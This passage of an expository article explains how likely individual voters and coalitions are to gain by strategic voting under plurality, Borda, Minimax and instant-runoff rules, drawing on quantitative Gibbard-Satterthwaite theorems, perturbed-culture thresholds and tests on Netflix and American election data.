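Ines would care more about whether *she* could gain, and whether she would find the right ballot. The chances are lower:

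| Plurality, three cities, random rankings | 5 voters | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one voter could gain by misreporting alone | 23% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| A given voter could gain | 6.2% | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| A given voter gains if she picks a false ranking at random | 2.5% | 0.10% | 0.010% |

The figures for five voters are exact and the others are close approximations. In a large electorate, a voter can gain only if the top two cities are within a vote of each other and she ranks the winner last and the runner-up second. About a sixth of voters have that ranking. Of her five possible false rankings, the two that put the runner-up first both work.

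A strategic vote is less likely to work in a larger electorate because the vote gaps between the cities are wider. With 10,000 random voters, each city gets about 3,333 votes, and two cities typically finish several dozen votes apart. The typical gap grows with the square root of the number of voters, n, so the chance of a gap as small as one vote falls in proportion to 1/√n, dropping to a tenth when there are a hundred times as many voters.

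### Could a better rule make manipulation vanishingly rare?

A voting rule can have so few manipulable profiles that voters would almost never encounter one. One example is a dictatorship with the winner changed in a single profile. Any theorem showing that manipulation is not rare must therefore exclude rules that are almost dictatorships, and also rules that almost never elect a third candidate.

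The usual measure, ε, is the smallest share of profiles in which the winner would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship or leave it with at most two possible winners. For the committee's plurality vote, ε is 21%, because Cairo wins in 21% of the profiles and giving those elections to the other cities would leave only two possible winners. Turning the rule into a dictatorship would take more changes.

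Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, assume impartial culture and let one voter replace her ranking with a random one. Let Mᵢ be the chance that this gives voter i a result she prefers. They prove that for every rule with three candidates,

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C × ε⁶,

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on the number of voters. A randomly chosen voter therefore succeeds with a chance of at least Cε⁶/n. The constant is extremely small. If the rule is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, ε² replaces ε⁶ and the constant is more reasonable.

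Their proof is an approximate version of Gibbard's. If random misreports rarely help the voter, then the choice between Athens and Berlin can depend only slightly on where voters rank Cairo. One can then construct a group ranking that satisfies Arrow's independence condition and rarely contains a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem shows that such a ranking must be close to a dictator's, or close to one that always puts the same candidate at the top or the bottom. In either case, the original rule must have been close to one of the exceptions.

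*The Geometry of Manipulation*, by Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel, covers neutral rules with four or more candidates. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, by Mossel and Rácz (2011), removed the neutrality condition. Removing it matters because a fixed tie-breaking order favours some candidates over others, and because ballots can include people who cannot take office, such as a dead man who received 828 votes in New York's 2010 State Senate elections.

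With m candidates, the share of profiles in which a single voter can gain is at least:

| Result | Rules covered | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of Manipulation* | Neutral, m ≥ 4 | ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | All, m ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) |

These guarantees are numerically very weak. For the committee of five, the second is less than one in 10¹⁶⁵, whereas the ordinary theorem already guarantees one profile in 7,776. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it.

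The form of the bound matters more than its size. It is *polynomial*, so doubling the electorate divides it by a fixed number, however many voters there were before. The ordinary theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile among all possible profiles, and with four candidates each additional voter multiplies the number of possible profiles by 24. With 10,000 voters, the guarantee is one profile in about 10¹³⁸⁰². The new bound is still less than one in 10⁴⁰⁶, but it is far larger than that. For a rule that is well away from the exceptions, manipulable profiles cannot become exponentially rare as the electorate grows.

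### Random shuffling against hard problems

These results give further reason to doubt that computational difficulty can protect elections from strategic voting. NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, and finding a strategic vote in a random election may be much easier.

*The Geometry of Manipulation* describes a simple method of picking a voter at random and shuffling four candidates who are next to each other in her ranking. For a neutral rule under impartial culture, this gives her a better result with a probability of at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴). A computer only has to shuffle the candidates, run the count and check whether she prefers the new winner. The paper concludes that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

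Friedgut and colleagues explain that this doesn't settle the matter, because real votes are far from uniformly random. The successful manipulations may also come from a small minority of voters, while most voters have no manipulation or cannot find one efficiently. The Friedgut theorem itself has no bearing on how hard it is to compute a manipulation, because it covers only three candidates.

The second objection matters more to a voter. In a random plurality election with 10,000 voters and three cities, more than 99.7% of voters have no profitable misreport, so shuffling their rankings cannot help them. A polynomial bound is compatible with odds this poor. *The Geometry of Manipulation* uses plurality to show that the share of manipulable profiles must sometimes shrink as the electorate grows.

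### Ten voters are ten times as dangerous as one

Suppose now that up to B voters can coordinate their ballots. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, works out how likely it is that some group of this size could get a result that all its members prefer. Under impartial culture, with a fixed number of candidates and a large enough electorate, the chance is of the order of

B/√n, or of the order of 1 once B exceeds √n.

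This holds for plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting, Minimax and several other rules. "Of the order of" means the chance lies between two fixed multiples of the expression.

With 10,000 voters, √n is 100, so B/√n is 1% for a single voter and 10% for a group of ten. For plurality with three cities, a small group's chance of success is about 1.5 times B/√n, or 1.5% for the single voter and 15% for the group of ten. With a million voters, a group of ten has about a 1.5% chance. A group would need roughly a thousand people, or 0.1% of the electorate, to be likely to succeed.

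The typical gap between candidates again explains this. If the gap is spread over a range of about √n votes, a group that can overturn a gap of B votes will succeed about B/√n of the time.

Electing the candidate who would otherwise come *last* is much harder, because the group must overcome several gaps at once. Xia finds that under plurality or the Borda count, a group of B voters among n, with m candidates, has a chance of the order of (B/√n) to the power m − 1. For ten voters among 10,000, with four candidates, the chance is roughly one in a thousand instead of one in ten.

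These rates are a poor guide to choosing a voting rule. They are the same for all the rules just named, and Xia warns that the multiplying factors they leave out may grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

### When anyone may join the group

If there is no limit on the size of the group, voters acting together can nearly always overturn the plurality result in a large random election with three cities. The winner has about a third of the votes, but about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner, and that rival wins if they all vote for it. This is true even with a million voters, when a single voter can almost never change the result.

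K. H. Kim and F. W. Roush proved in 1996 that, under impartial culture, the chance that some group could gain by voting strategically also tends to 100% as the electorate grows for Minimax, and for the Borda count and nearly every other rule that awards points by place. De Panafieu and colleagues report the same result for elections with at least four candidates under the two-round system, in which the top two go to a runoff.

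Instant-runoff voting does better. de Panafieu and colleagues calculated its limits for up to fourteen candidates, including these:

| Candidates | Chance that some group could gain under instant runoff |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 14 | 96% |

The limit is always below 100%, though it approaches 100% as the number of candidates rises.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains this resistance with the *Super Condorcet Winner*, a candidate who gets more than half of the first places against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on for every larger set of rivals. Such a candidate wins under instant runoff, and no group of voters can prevent this by voting strategically.

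To see why, suppose Athens is a Super Condorcet Winner and a group wants Berlin to win instead. As long as Berlin is still in the race, anyone whose honest ballot counts for Athens prefers Athens to Berlin, so that voter isn't in the group. The group therefore cannot take any votes from Athens. Athens stays above the average in every round, so it is never in last place.

Every election with a Super Condorcet Winner has this protection, but some elections without one have it too. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that these exceptions become negligible in large random elections, and used this result to obtain the percentages. Alaska's special election had no Super Condorcet Winner, because Begich, the Condorcet winner, had only 28.5% of the first choices among three candidates.

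### One popular ranking

Impartial culture is an odd model of an electorate because it makes all candidates equally popular apart from chance. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, uses a model called *perturbed culture*, where each voter adopts the same particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The candidate at the top of that shared ranking is the likely winner.

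Each standard rule based on rankings has a threshold for θ. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group could gain tends to 100% if θ is below the threshold and to zero if θ is above it. The convergence is exponentially fast in both cases, so the limits can be informative for real electorates unless θ is close to the threshold.

The plurality threshold takes only a few lines to derive. The leader's share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/m. Everyone with the popular ranking prefers the leader to any given rival, as do half of the other voters, so the rival can recruit a share of (1 − θ)/2. The group succeeds if

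(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

which means that θ is less than (m − 2)/(3m − 2). With five candidates, that is 3/13, or about 23%.

| Rule | Threshold for m ≥ 3 candidates | With 5 candidates | Leader's first places at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Minimax | 1/7 | 14.3% | 31.4% |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| Borda count | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 50% | 60% |

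For instant runoff, any θ above zero is enough in a sufficiently large electorate. Among k candidates, the leader's expected share is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is always above the average of 1/k, so the leader is almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner.

Under Minimax, a group that supports Berlin against the leader, Athens, has to make Athens lose to some third city by at least as much as Berlin loses in its worst defeat. Voters who prefer Athens to both Berlin and the third city make this harder. Their share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, which exceeds the share who prefer Berlin to Athens when θ is above 1/7, however many candidates there are.

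The Borda count does badly because the popular ranking also helps its second candidate. With five candidates, each ballot with that ranking gives the leader four points and the second candidate three. When θ is just under 50%, the leader has almost 60% of the first places. Each dishonest ballot moves only a few points, but the quarter of the electorate that prefers the second candidate to the leader can together make up the difference by burying the leader.

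### What four per cent does to the odds

A slight departure from impartial culture has opposite effects on single voters and groups. In a plurality election with three candidates, 10,000 voters and θ = 4%, the leader's expected share of the vote is 36% and each rival's is 32%.

| Chance of being able to gain under plurality | θ = 0 | θ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one voter, acting alone | 1.5% | About 1 in 7 million |
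| Some group of any size | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The leader is now ahead by about 400 votes on average, so a near-tie that one voter could swing is extremely unlikely. But 48% of voters still prefer any given rival to the leader, which is more than enough for a group to change the result by voting strategically. Under instant runoff, the same 4% makes the leader a Super Condorcet Winner more than 99.9% of the time, so groups almost always fail too.

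For single voters in large elections, impartial culture usually overstates the chance of manipulation because it assumes that the candidates are evenly matched. Xia proves that the chance is still at most of order B/√n for many other patterns of preference, provided that voters choose independently and every ranking has at least some fixed chance. A scandal or a late poll can break that independence by moving many voters at once. Xia represents such shifts by letting an imaginary adversary alter a fixed share of the ballots. In the worst case, the chance of manipulation then no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

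No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of preferences because, as Friedgut and colleagues point out, one can always choose a distribution in which only non-manipulable profiles occur. Manipulation leverage requires no assumption about the distribution, which Berker and colleagues count as an advantage.

### Films and American elections

Durand tested the thresholds on two collections of real preferences:

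| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Films | Candidates in American elections |
| Original profiles | 2,243 | 162 |
| Profiles after adding random variation | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Candidates or films per profile | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters per profile | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |

For each profile and rule, a program looked for a group of voters of any size that could gain by voting strategically. Under instant runoff, it found one in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles, regardless of the number of films. Impartial culture predicts 50% with five candidates and 88% with ten, so it is a poor guide to the level of risk.

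The perturbed model was much better at predicting the order of the rules. With five candidates, the ranking by threshold closely matched the ranking by observed rates in both collections, although the rates were much lower in the political elections. The model also predicts that plurality and Minimax do equally well with three candidates and that plurality falls behind with more, and the Netflix data follow that pattern. It failed mainly on Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules, and it doesn't cover approval or score voting.

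This is impressive for a model whose only adjustable setting is the number of candidates. But the 10,044 political profiles come from only 162 elections, with about 62 variations of each, so the evidence is thinner than it looks.

Missing rankings are another problem, because many American voters rank only one or two candidates and Durand completes their ballots at random. In Alaska, 11,290 people ranked only Begich. Random completion would make about half of them prefer Palin to Peltola, and so count them as possible recruits for a group trying to elect Palin. Since they expressed no such preference, this may overstate what groups could do. The Netflix ratings have fewer such gaps, but liking a film is quite different from wanting someone to govern.

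### Regret is easier than planning

Durand allows group rates to be read as vulnerability before the vote. De Panafieu and colleagues prefer to read them as regret afterwards, which is safer for large electorates.

In the plurality model with five candidates and θ at 20%, the leader has 36% of the votes, but 40% of voters prefer any given rival to the leader. For each of the four rivals, the voters who prefer that rival could therefore overturn the result by all voting for it. These four groups overlap, and a voter who ranks the leader last belongs to all of them. Before the election, the voters in a group would have to agree on one rival, although most of them have a different favourite. The calculation also assumes that everyone outside the group votes honestly.

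Other rules require even more coordination. In a large random election with four cities under the two-round system, suppose Cairo would win and the voters who prefer Athens to Cairo want to stop it. In the manipulation that de Panafieu and colleagues construct, between two-thirds and three-quarters of these voters put Athens first and the rest put Berlin first. If too many choose Athens, Berlin doesn't get enough votes to keep Cairo out of the runoff, and if too few do, Athens loses the runoff to Berlin. About half the electorate would have to divide itself this precisely, using rankings that nobody sees until the votes are in.
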